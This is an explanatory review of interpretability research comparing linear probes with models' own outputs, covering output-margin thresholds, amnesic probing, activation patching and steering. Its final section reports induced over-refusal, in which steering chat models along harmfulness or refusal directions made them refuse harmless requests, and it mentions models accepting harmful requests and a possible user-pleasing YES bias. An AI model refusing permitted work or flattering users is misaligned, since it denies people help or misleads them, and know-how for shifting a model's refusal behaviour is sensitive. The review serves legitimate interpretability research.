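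Goel and colleagues found that linear probes distinguished corrupted from clean contexts with an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.997. Holding out entire problems changed the score by at most 0.003, and a probe trained on four types of error still detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case. But the same probes were no better than guessing at predicting which problems the model would get wrong because of the corruption, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

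Much of this contrast follows from the study's design. The failure score compares corrupted problems only with one another. All of them contain an error, so a perfect detector gives them all high scores, and the small differences between those scores may be unrelated to the outcome. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a signal can saturate in this way. The near-chance result shows that excellent error detection is of little help in predicting what a model will do next, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the error.

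The models also solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems without extended reasoning, so most corrupted problems could not count as failures caused by the corruption. Each model produced only 258 responses over three conditions, or 86 per condition if they were evenly divided. With 20 failures among 86 problems, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 0.07, so a modest relationship in any single model could have been missed. The consistent results across models make a strong relationship unlikely.

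Some probes may have relied more on the text than on anything the models computed. When Goel and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt, a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0, before any attention step. At the last token, the AUROC was exactly 0.5 at layer 0 and rose by about 0.4 after one layer, so the model's computation did contribute there.

In a further experiment, the model regenerated the suspect step whenever the probe fired, and the new version replaced the corrupted one in the context. The probe then fired in 32–39% of cases, down from 96–100%, but accuracy did not improve in proportion. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the replacement turned 21 wrong answers into right ones and 16 right answers into wrong ones. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that what the probe detects is not necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers.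 The models also failed most clean problems, so removing the error often left them with a problem they couldn't solve.

### Unused in one test is not unusable

Someone who claims that a model has information it fails to act on can accept all of this and still defend the weaker claim that the information is there, and that a different prompt, further training or a different final step would let the model use it. Ravichander and colleagues allow for a version of this, arguing that probes can show what information is available when someone reuses a model's representations for another purpose, however the information got there.

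*Learning to Read Out* (2026) provides direct evidence from Pythia, a family of open models with versions saved throughout training. Early in training, the models' hidden states distinguish singular from plural subjects before their answers do. In the 1-billion-parameter model after 1,000 training steps, accuracy on a simple verb-agreement task was 80.0%. It rose to 92.5% when the researchers kept the same hidden states and replaced only the matrix that turns them into token scores, using the one from the end of training. The gain depends on the later matrix's coordinate frame, so it does not come purely from better use of the same hidden states, but the early model clearly carried information that its own final step did not use.

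Whether a model can use information also depends on where the information is. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied models that miscount the letters in a word. Probes on the word's own tokens were more than 90% accurate in the early layers, but probes on the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes its answer, stayed below 80%. The researchers conclude that the models represent the answer and fail to use it. The lower accuracy at the last token could also mean that some of the information never reaches that token, in which case a better final step would recover only part of it.

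The weaker claim is about what a modified model could do, and how much we can learn about the original model depends on the size of the modification. Replacing the final matrix leaves the hidden states intact, so if the modified model succeeds, that is fairly good evidence that the information was ready to use. Success after retraining with a method such as LoRA is weaker evidence, because training can change the hidden states too.

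## Whether the information already reaches the model's own output probabilities

Replacing a model's final matrix shows what a modified model could do. A simpler measurement uses the scores that the unmodified model gives every candidate answer before it writes anything. If those scores rank right answers above wrong ones, the information reached the output and was lost only when the model turned the scores into text. Anyone who can see the output probabilities could then recover it, and a probe on the hidden states might add little.

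### Scoring the same answers in two ways

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) compares the two sources of information directly. The study collects many candidate answers to a factual question and scores each one. Its measure of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. This is close to an AUROC calculated within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure.

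K depends on how the answers get their scores. An external method may use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an internal method may use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge, on this definition, if some internal method yields a clearly higher K than every external one. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external methods:

- the probability that the model writes the answer;
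- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length;
- P(True), the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether a given answer is correct.

Their internal method was a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and the candidate answer.

One study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them right or wrong, and added the reference answer if it was not among them. One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows some of the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

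| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe gets a perfect K because it ranks both correct answers above the other candidates, and K depends only on the order. It scored all six candidates below 0.5, so a yes-no cut-off at 0.5 would have rejected the correct answers too. "Volvo" scored only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

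In all twelve combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher K than the best external method. The average relative gain was 40%, which would raise a K of 0.5 to 0.7. The gain was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. The best external method was always P(True), so the models were better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

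Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score gave a smaller practical gain, raising accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% on average. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the sampled answers had always included the reference answer.

A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gap in K, because adding the same number to every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged. But the offset can differ between answers. For example, a model may give "BMW" a high probability partly because it is a common answer to questions of this kind. The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the external methods had no training. A classifier trained on the same labels, but given only the three external scores, would be a fairer baseline. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 40% gap comes from information that the probabilities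 lack and how much comes from training.

In an earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), an overlapping group (Orgad, Toker and colleagues) let models answer freely and probed the tokens containing the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85 for predicting whether Mistral 7B Instruct's answers were correct, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79.

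Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This barely improved accuracy on questions the model usually answered correctly, but it added 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions that the model mostly answered wrongly or inconsistently. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently generate a wrong one.

Part of that pattern follows from how Orgad and colleagues formed the groups. One group contains questions on which at least half of the samples give the same wrong answer, so a majority vote is almost bound to fail, and a probe with modest information can beat it easily. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another usually beat guessing, but they rarely beat a method that uses only the lowest score among the answer's tokens.

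### An answer that depends on one number

It is hard to tell where information is lost when a model can phrase its answer in many ways, so Villuri and colleagues restricted the answer to one word. They gave a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. They wrote out 30 logical structures for 20 topics each, which gave 600 valid conclusions, and paired each with an invalid one that differed by a single edit, usually an added or removed negation. The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions.

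They trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. They chose the layer using only the training structures. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 and was right on 89.8% of the questions.

Suppose that the program only lets the model choose between YES and NO. The answer then depends only on the difference between the scores of these two words, the output margin m:

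m = score(YES) − score(NO) = u · h

answer = sign(m), which means YES if m is above zero and NO if it is below

Here h is the final hidden state, and u is the output matrix's row for YES minus its row for NO. A linear probe computes w · h + b, so the output margin u · h works like a probe with u in place of w and no b, but nobody fitted u to this task. The model answers correctly only if u points along the direction that separates valid from invalid conclusions, and if zero falls between the margins of the two groups.

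In the 0.6B model, the first condition mostly held, since the margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The second failed because all 1,200 margins were positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES.

Villuri and colleagues corrected this by changing only the cut-off. They chose the new value, about 2.93, on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth, which raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and needs no labelled examples, but it requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. The new cut-off recovers 31 of the roughly 40 percentage points between the model's accuracy and the probe's.

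Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. With four examples, the mean margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to about 81%. The AUROC of the margin rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mainly moved the margins relative to zero. When the model reasoned at length before answering, accuracy reached 90.2%. No single cut-off on the original margins came close to that accuracy, so the written reasoning probably added computation.

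The offset varies a good deal with the wording of the question. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had an ordinary meaning, accuracy fell as the mean margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). When the mean margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance, however well the margin ranked the conclusions.

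Training models to please their users could bias them towards YES, but the 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before instruction tuning. The 4B model had almost none at that stage.

### Wrong threshold, wrong direction, or nothing there

When a model's answers carry no information, the AUROCs of the margin and the probe together suggest why. For example, suppose the final hidden state has two numbers and u = (1, 0), so the margin is the first number.

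- Wrong threshold: valid conclusions give (5, 0) and invalid ones (3, 0). The margins are 5 and 3, so the answer is always YES, and moving the cut-off to 4 corrects every answer.
- Wrong direction: valid conclusions give (5, 1) and invalid ones (5, −1). The margin is always 5, so no cut-off helps, but a probe with weights (0, 1) separates them perfectly.
- Nothing there: both give (5, 0), and no probe on this hidden state can tell them apart.

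| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | Subtract one number from the margin |
| Wrong direction | Near 0.5 | High | Change the hidden states or the output matrix |
| Nothing there | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither of these |

Villuri and colleagues define the last diagnosis by what linear probes can find, so a model might still encode the property in a form that linear probes miss. Real models can also have more than one problem at once. At 0.6B the threshold was the main fault, but the direction was also slightly off. Valid and invalid conclusions were 75% as far apart along u as along the probe's direction. At 4B the two distances were equal.

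The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks accordingly. The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen3, with the model restricted to the two answer words.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Probe's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

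Villuri and colleagues calculated the last column from unrounded figures. For the 8B model, the 95% interval for the advantage is about 0.000 to 0.019, so the advantage is barely distinguishable from zero. On this task, the larger models' output scores therefore contain almost all the information the probes found.

The 8B model's results also show how scoring can create a gap. When it could write freely, its accuracy was 84.8%, below the 4B model's 93.2%. However, 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted these as errors. It was right on 93.7% of the other replies.

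One result fits none of the three diagnoses. In some prompts the model had to answer with an arbitrary letter, for example B if the conclusion followed and A if it did not. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it almost always ranked conclusions that followed below those that did not. The output probabilities therefore contained the verdict, but attached to the wrong letter. Reversing the sign of the margin would correct this, but moving the cut-off would not.

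### How much the probe owes to surface cues

A negated conclusion often sounds less plausible than the original, so a probe might detect invalid conclusions without relying on the premises. Villuri and colleagues checked this by removing the premises from the prompt. The AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so the conclusion alone provided much of the signal. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles exchanged, the AUROC fell from 0.915 to 0.592, so the premises clearly mattered in that case.

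They also built a task without such cues. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model must say whether it ends at a candidate position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path of the same length, so the candidate position alone doesn't reveal the answer. A probe given only that position scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time.

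On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no signal to detect. This small gap shows that the method does not produce a large gap wherever a model fails. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. These shorter paths limit the claim that the threshold is the main problem, because the margin is too weak for any threshold to help much, and the probe's advantage of 0.118 is larger than on the logic task.

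Villuri and colleagues adopted the one-word format after testing the usual design, in which a model writes its answer freely and a probe predicts whether the answer is right. In that test, they compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness. When correctness was judged by keyword overlap, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.870 on new logical structures and the probe reached 0.856. When two stronger language models judged correctness instead, the classifier beat the probes on the 4B model by 12 to 13 points (0.947 against 0.818 under the stricter standard).

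This was because these models often failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a wrong answer usually looked wrong. Villuri and colleagues conclude only that this design cannot show that the hidden states held more information than the visible text. The same objection could apply to the free answers that Orgad and colleagues studied, most of which they also graded automatically, without a language model as judge. But trivia answers are short facts, so their form probably reveals less about whether they are correct.

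### Gaps that remain after recalibration

The experiments in *Decodable but Not Actionable* seem to show a gap between linear probes and the models' own answers that no threshold explains. Eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters read the coordinates of the elements in a technical drawing and chose the relation between two of them, such as parallel, tangent or concentric, from eight options. The probes' macro-F1 scores were between 0.683 and 0.725, and the models' own choices scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each option and averages the results, and random guessing gives 0.125.

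Mistral 7B had the lowest of these scores, a macro-F1 of 0.028. With eight equally common options, always giving the same answer would earn that score and be right an eighth of the time. Mistral 7B chose "coincident" for 99.8% of the pairs, which resembles the model that always answered YES and suggests a strong preference for one label.

The researchers tested for such preferences with content-free calibration, which runs the prompt with a placeholder instead of real content, measures which labels the model favours, and corrects its scores for that preference. The models' macro-F1 rose to between 0.142 and 0.380, which left a gap of 0.345 to 0.562. Villuri and colleagues found that content-free calibration also failed on their logic task, because the estimated offset changed by two standard deviations from one placeholder to another. It brought the 0.6B model to 55.9%, while one fitted number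 brought it to 81.0%. Label preferences that appear only with real content could therefore still explain part of the remaining gap in geometry. A correction fitted on real drawings, with one number per label, would test this more directly.

Two further results suggest that label preferences are not the whole explanation. Four worked examples, which were enough to recentre the margin on the logic task, raised Qwen 2.5 3B's score only from 0.089 to 0.138. After light retraining on 400 labelled pairs, three of the models scored 0.637 to 0.699, slightly above the 0.611 to 0.627 scored by probes trained on the same pairs.

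The probe scores also need to be compared with how well the coordinates alone predict the answer. Decision trees trained on the raw numbers, without any language model, scored about 0.70 when they had plenty of data. Probes on untrained networks scored between 0.475 and 0.546. Pretraining therefore added roughly 0.2 to the probe score, and a linear probe could get much of the rest from an untrained network.

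Lu and colleagues also find a gap at the output, in their test of whether models can tell who is to leave in "John promised Mary to leave". They measure three levels on the same 48 sentences:

- Behaviour is the share of sentences for which the model makes the right person more probable than the wrong one, averaged over two prompts.
- The middle level applies the model's own output matrix to the hidden states of each layer and reports the layer that most often scores the right person higher.
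- The top level is the accuracy of the best linear probe.

Qwen3 14B scored 79.2% on behaviour, 79.2% on the middle level and 100% with the probe. In all seven models, the average score was lowest for behaviour and highest for the probe, apart from ties. Lu and colleagues conclude that the information is in the hidden states and that the gap arises at the output.

The choice of scores favours this order. Behaviour is an average, while the middle level is the best of many layers and the probe score is the best over all layers and five token combinations. Each of the 48 sentences counts for about two points, and the 95% intervals around individual scores are 23 to 42 points wide.

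The middle level also differs from the ranking that Villuri and colleagues measured, because it counts how often the right person gets the higher score. A constant preference for the nearest noun therefore lowers it. An AUROC of the score differences would show whether a low result comes from such a preference or from a failure to distinguish the two kinds of sentence.

Lu and colleagues tested whether their probes only recognised the verb by holding out all the sentences with a given verb at once. In six of the seven models, including the 0.6B model with the widest gap, the probe's accuracy on "promised" sentences then fell by 30 points or more, so it had relied heavily on verb identity. The German sentences of the "promised" type all use the same verb, which makes this shortcut easy. Only the 14B model passed. Its probe's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 94.4% with the standard choice of tokens,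 and from 100% to 88.9% when given only the verb's hidden state.

At 14B, however, the gap depends on how the model is tested. When Lu and colleagues presented the two people in both orders and averaged the results, accuracy rose to 91.7% in one version and 93.8% in another, only three or four fewer correct sentences than the probe. The model's difficulty with "promised" also disappeared. In the first version, it scored 93.8% on those sentences and 89.6% on the "told" sentences. A third way of scoring, without the averaging, gave 70.8%.

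Lu and colleagues cite the averaged results as evidence against bias from option order. The results support this for the 0.6B model, which stayed at 50.0% and 56.2%, but that model's probe had relied on the verb. For the 14B model, whose probe is trustworthy, averaging closes most of the gap. The study therefore offers no clear case of a trustworthy probe with a large gap.

### Making the prediction follow the probe

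If the model's output relies on the wrong direction, one could try to move the right signal into the direction it uses. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, train two linear probes on the same hidden states. A knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and a prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose.

Park and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven sets of questions. On most tests of factual and scientific knowledge, the knowledge probe was at most 0.2 points more accurate than the model, and sometimes slightly less accurate. The large gaps were on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions (21.3 points for Qwen and 19.6 for Llama), and on BBQ, which tests social bias (up to 29.3 points, for Llama on questions about age).

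Their method, KAPPA, changes the hidden state h during the run. Leaving out constants, it looks for the new state h′ closest to h such that

(prediction probe's weights) · h′ = (knowledge probe's weights) · h

for every option. If the knowledge probe gives two options the scores 0.2 and 1.5, and the prediction probe gives them 2.0 and 0.3, KAPPA shifts the hidden state just far enough for the prediction probe to give 0.2 and 1.5 as well. The later layers then continue from the shifted state.

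On TruthfulQA, this raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3%. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose only from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its probe reached 80.1%. The gap also appears in a larger model, Qwen3 14B, whose accuracy rose from 71.6% to 77.7% while its probe reached 85.8%.

The knowledge probe learned from the correct answers to questions in the same benchmark, so KAPPA writes an outside classifier's prediction into the hidden state. KAPPA's success shows that later layers respond to the edited signal, but not that the unedited model had this prediction in a usable form. If the probe had learned a quirk of the benchmark, KAPPA would write that into the hidden state too.

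Some of the gap may also come from a constant bias in the model's answers. In the BBQ questions, about half of the correct answers are "undetermined", but Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe can learn from the labels to correct a bias against that option. One of Park and colleagues' comparison methods adds the same vector to the hidden state for every question. On TruthfulQA, it raised Mistral 7B from 40.7% to 52.8%, over 40% of the distance to the probe's 69.5%. A fixed shift can therefore close a sizeable part of the gap in that model without reading the answer to each question from its hidden state.

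KAPPA's directions mostly do not transfer between sets of questions, except between tasks that need similar skills. When the model answered TruthfulQA freely, KAPPA raised accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 7B got 91.6% right when it could write freely and 47.8% when it had to pick one of four options directly. The knowledge probe reached only 50.3% on the multiple-choice version, so most of the right answers were not linearly decodable when the model chose. The model reached them only when it could work through the problem in writing.

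## Changing the internal state to test whether information is used

KAPPA edits hidden states to improve a model's answers. Researchers can also use such edits as a test by changing a hidden state while the model runs, keeping the prompt the same, and checking whether the output changes. This causal intervention is a stricter test than probing because a probe only reads the hidden state.

Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, express the difference between observing and intervening with two probabilities:

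- P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability of outcome y in cases where X happens to be x.
- P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability of outcome y after someone sets X to x.

A hazardous message affects both a language model's hidden state at layer 15 and its answer, so the two can correlate even if the answer never depends on what a probe reads at that layer. Setting the hidden state directly breaks its link to the prompt, so any resulting change in the answer comes from the change to the hidden state.

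Three interventions are common. In the table, h is the original hidden state and h′ the changed one.

| Intervention | Change | What an effect on behaviour supports | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | h′ = h − (w·h)w | The model needed something along direction w | Remove random directions instead |
| Patching | h′ = the hidden state from another input | This layer and position carry what separates the two inputs | Patch other layers, or use a donor that should not help |
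| Steering | h′ = h + αv | A push along direction v is enough to produce the behaviour | Push along an unrelated direction, and check unrelated behaviour |

### Removing a property

In the removal formula, w is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1. For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the score w·h is 2.6, so h′ = h − 2.6w = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08). The score of h′ is 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. The removal gives every input a score of zero and leaves the part of its hidden state at right angles to w unchanged.

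Removing the directions that one probe uses is seldom enough, because a new probe can often find the property along other directions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore train a new probe on what remains, remove the directions it uses, and repeat until a new probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. The model then makes its predictions from the remaining hidden states. If this worsens the predictions more than removing the same number of random directions does, they depended on something in the directions that the probes found.

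They tested this on the base version of BERT, whose hidden states have 768 numbers. In the main experiment, BERT read a whole sentence and predicted each of its words from the last hidden state with 94% accuracy. The table shows the effect of removing each of six grammatical properties.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
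|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

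A probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much the model depends on a property. The probe for the start of a phrase beats guessing by 26 points, but removing that property did not hurt the model's performance. The probe for types of name beats guessing by only 7 points, yet removing that property lowered performance by 11 points, compared with 1 point for removing random directions.

Elazar and colleagues claim more generally that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance, and report a p-value of 0.871. The correlation they print beside it is 8.5, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Ranking the six properties by probe accuracy and by damage gives a rank correlation of −0.09, which is consistent with the p-value. But with only six properties, a rank correlation must be about 0.89 or more to be significant, so the test could easily miss a strong relationship.

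The measure of damage is also doubtful, because removing 738 random directions out of 768 destroys almost everything, whatever the property. If damage means the loss beyond the random control, grammatical role drops from first place to fourth and the rank correlation with probe accuracy rises to 0.58, which is still not significant. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking properties by importance for this reason. The phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation, because few directions were removed and the random control did no harm either.

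Removing a property can also destroy other information. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the stripped model the correct label for each word as an extra input and retrained its final step. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for five properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical role, so removing grammatical role had also removed other information.

The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last step of one task. BERT's original training task is harder because the model has to predict a hidden word from its context, which it did correctly 57.7% of the time. Removing information about where phrases start lowered this to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for random removal. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random removal. The model therefore made a little use of phrase boundaries in this task. When Elazar and colleagues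 removed information from earlier layers, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle of the network.

Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions in both settings. With hidden words, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. The errors reflected the missing information. In some sentences, for example, BERT predicted "rotate" where it had previously predicted "and". The removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read parts of speech accurately only in the last layers. The layer where a probe works best may therefore not be the layer where the information matters.

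A model may also use a property even if removing it has no effect on the model's behavior. The method removes only what linear probes can find, and later layers can evidently rebuild much of what was removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

### Unused directions in a model that matches brackets

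In grammar, nobody knows in advance which information a model should use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, avoids this problem with an artificial language made of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers trained two-layer transformers with at most about 140,000 parameters, and these models predicted closing brackets almost perfectly even when the matching opening bracket was far away.

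Probes on the hidden states recovered the nesting depth (correlation 0.67 with the true depth) and, less well, the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs (0.35). A probe also identified the bracket to match with 100% accuracy. For this last signal, the researchers could inspect the attention step directly. At a closing bracket, the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention weight on the matching opening bracket.

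To test whether the model used this attention, they set the attention score between the two brackets to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives the opening bracket a weight of zero. The table compares this with removing the distance directions.

| What the researchers removed | Drop in accuracy | Drop with the random control |
|---|---|---|
| 2 distance directions | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
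| 8 distance directions | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 32 distance directions | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |
| Attention link to the matching bracket | 96.7 points | 1.4 points |

The distance results come from the base model, and the last row is an average over four harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that encode distance did much less harm than removing random ones, the opposite of what happened with parts of speech in BERT. A random direction usually overlaps slightly with many things the model uses, while the probe found a part of the hidden state that made little difference to the output. Removing the depth direction also had little or no effect.

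The paper summarises this by saying that only the attention link is causally used, but one of its appendices complicates that. Attention compares a query, computed from the hidden state at the current position, with a key computed from the hidden state at each earlier position. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys instead, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that attention probably uses the geometry that the probes decode. The appendix doesn't compare this with removing random directions, so the effect may be less specific to those directions than it looks.

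Timing could explain the conflict. The probes read hidden states from the final block. If the researchers also removed the directions there, the attention step that identifies the matching bracket had already run, so the removal could not affect it. A removal experiment therefore tests whether the steps after the removal depend on the information.

The mechanism also differs between training runs. Another run reached similar accuracy with the attention link in the first layer instead of the second. In a version of the study using simple English sentences, blocking the link from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four runs. In the fourth, the researchers had to block it in both layers to get the same effect.

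### Patching in a hidden state from another input

Activation patching replaces the hidden state of one input (the target) with the hidden state that the model computed for another (the donor):

h′(i, l) for the target = h(i, l) for the donor

where i is the position and l the layer. If the target's answer then changes to match the donor's, that layer and position carried enough of the difference between the two inputs to change the answer. Patching moves the whole hidden state, so it does not identify which property did the work. A common remedy is to use two inputs that differ in only one respect.

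In the bracket study, the researchers changed the type of one opening bracket, which made the model predict the wrong closing bracket. They then copied hidden states from the run on the unaltered string into the altered run, one position and one stage at a time. At the closing bracket, copying the state from before the second layer's attention step recovered none of the right answers, and copying the state from after it recovered all of them.

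We learn little from the 100% recovery because, as the appendix notes, the architecture guarantees it. After the last attention step, the prediction depends only on the hidden state at that position, so copying in the correct state must reproduce the correct output. The absence of any recovery before that step is more informative, because it indicates that the model retrieves the bracket type in the second layer's attention.

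Lu and colleagues patched hidden states in their grammar task. They took "promised" sentences that the 0.6-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen3 had answered wrongly and replaced the hidden states at the two names and the final verb with those from other sentences of the same type and language. They labeled these donor sentences "correct" or "wrong", apparently according to whether the model had answered them correctly. They then measured the share of wrong answers fixed by correct donors minus the share fixed by wrong donors. The subtraction accounts for answers that almost any disturbance might flip.

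At layer 26, this difference was 0.37, which means that correct donors rescued 37 percentage points more of the wrong answers than wrong donors did, not that accuracy rose by 37 points. Probes had worked best at layer 16, and Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning moved the usable form of the information about ten layers later. In two models without instruction tuning, the difference peaked at or near the probe's best layer (0.24 and 0.21). In the 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, it peaked at layer 27, ten layers after the probe's best layer, but reached only 0.19.

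Several details weaken the claim of a ten-layer shift. Each peak is the highest value among many layers. The ten-layer figure counts from layer 16, where the 0.6B model's probe worked best on all sentences together. On the "promised" sentences alone, which produced the 0.37, the probe worked best at layer 19, which would make the shift seven layers. The differences also vary widely between layers. On the "told" sentences, the 0.6B model's difference was −0.35 at layers 22 to 24 and +0.35 at layer 26. In the 14B model, it was −0.42 at layer 27, where the difference on the "promised" sentences peaked. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model has not yet settled on an answer in these layers, but with so few sentences, noise could also produce such swings.

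### Steering along a direction

Steering adds αv to the hidden state, where v is a direction and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the opposite way. If the push produces the behaviour, it was sufficient in that setting, but the model may not normally produce the behaviour this way. A strong enough push can also move the hidden state outside the range seen in training, where the output may break down. Researchers therefore test several strengths, try unrelated directions of the same length for comparison, and check that the model can still do unrelated tasks.

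Lu and colleagues also steered the 0.6B model along the direction their probe had found. They tried strengths (α) from −2 to 2 standard deviations, and later from −5 to 5, with positive values always pushing towards the right answer. None of the 18 wrong answers on "promised" sentences became right at any strength, and none of the 14 right answers on "told" sentences became wrong. At strengths of 3 or more, steering mainly favoured one answer position, regardless of which answer was correct.

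Lu and colleagues infer that the probe's direction is not the one the model uses when it answers. A simpler explanation is that the 0.6B model's probe relied on the identity of the verb. Its direction may then mostly represent "this verb is 'promised'", and strengthening that signal need not help the model choose the right person. The 14B model would be a better test because its probe also worked on new verbs, but Lu and colleagues report steering results only for the 0.6B model.

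### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Steering is more informative when two explanations predict opposite results. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used it on three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to separate a model's internal judgement that a request is harmful from its decision to refuse. Because these models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, a probe trained on typical cases could be detecting either the judgement or the decision.

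Zhao and colleagues first examined harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. They compared hidden states at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes fixed formatting tokens after the request. At the end of the request, these exceptions mostly grouped with requests of the same harmfulness, so accepted harmful requests lay closer to refused harmful ones than to accepted harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, they mostly grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them.

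The harmfulness direction is the average hidden state of harmful requests minus that of harmless ones, taken at the end of the request. The refusal direction is the average for refused requests minus that for accepted ones, taken at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2 the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. These results cannot show whether steering made the models treat the requests as harmful or simply made them refuse.

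To separate judging a request to be harmful from tending to refuse it, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if the request could and "No" otherwise. Judging the request to be harmful then leads the model to agree by saying "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse leads it to say "No".

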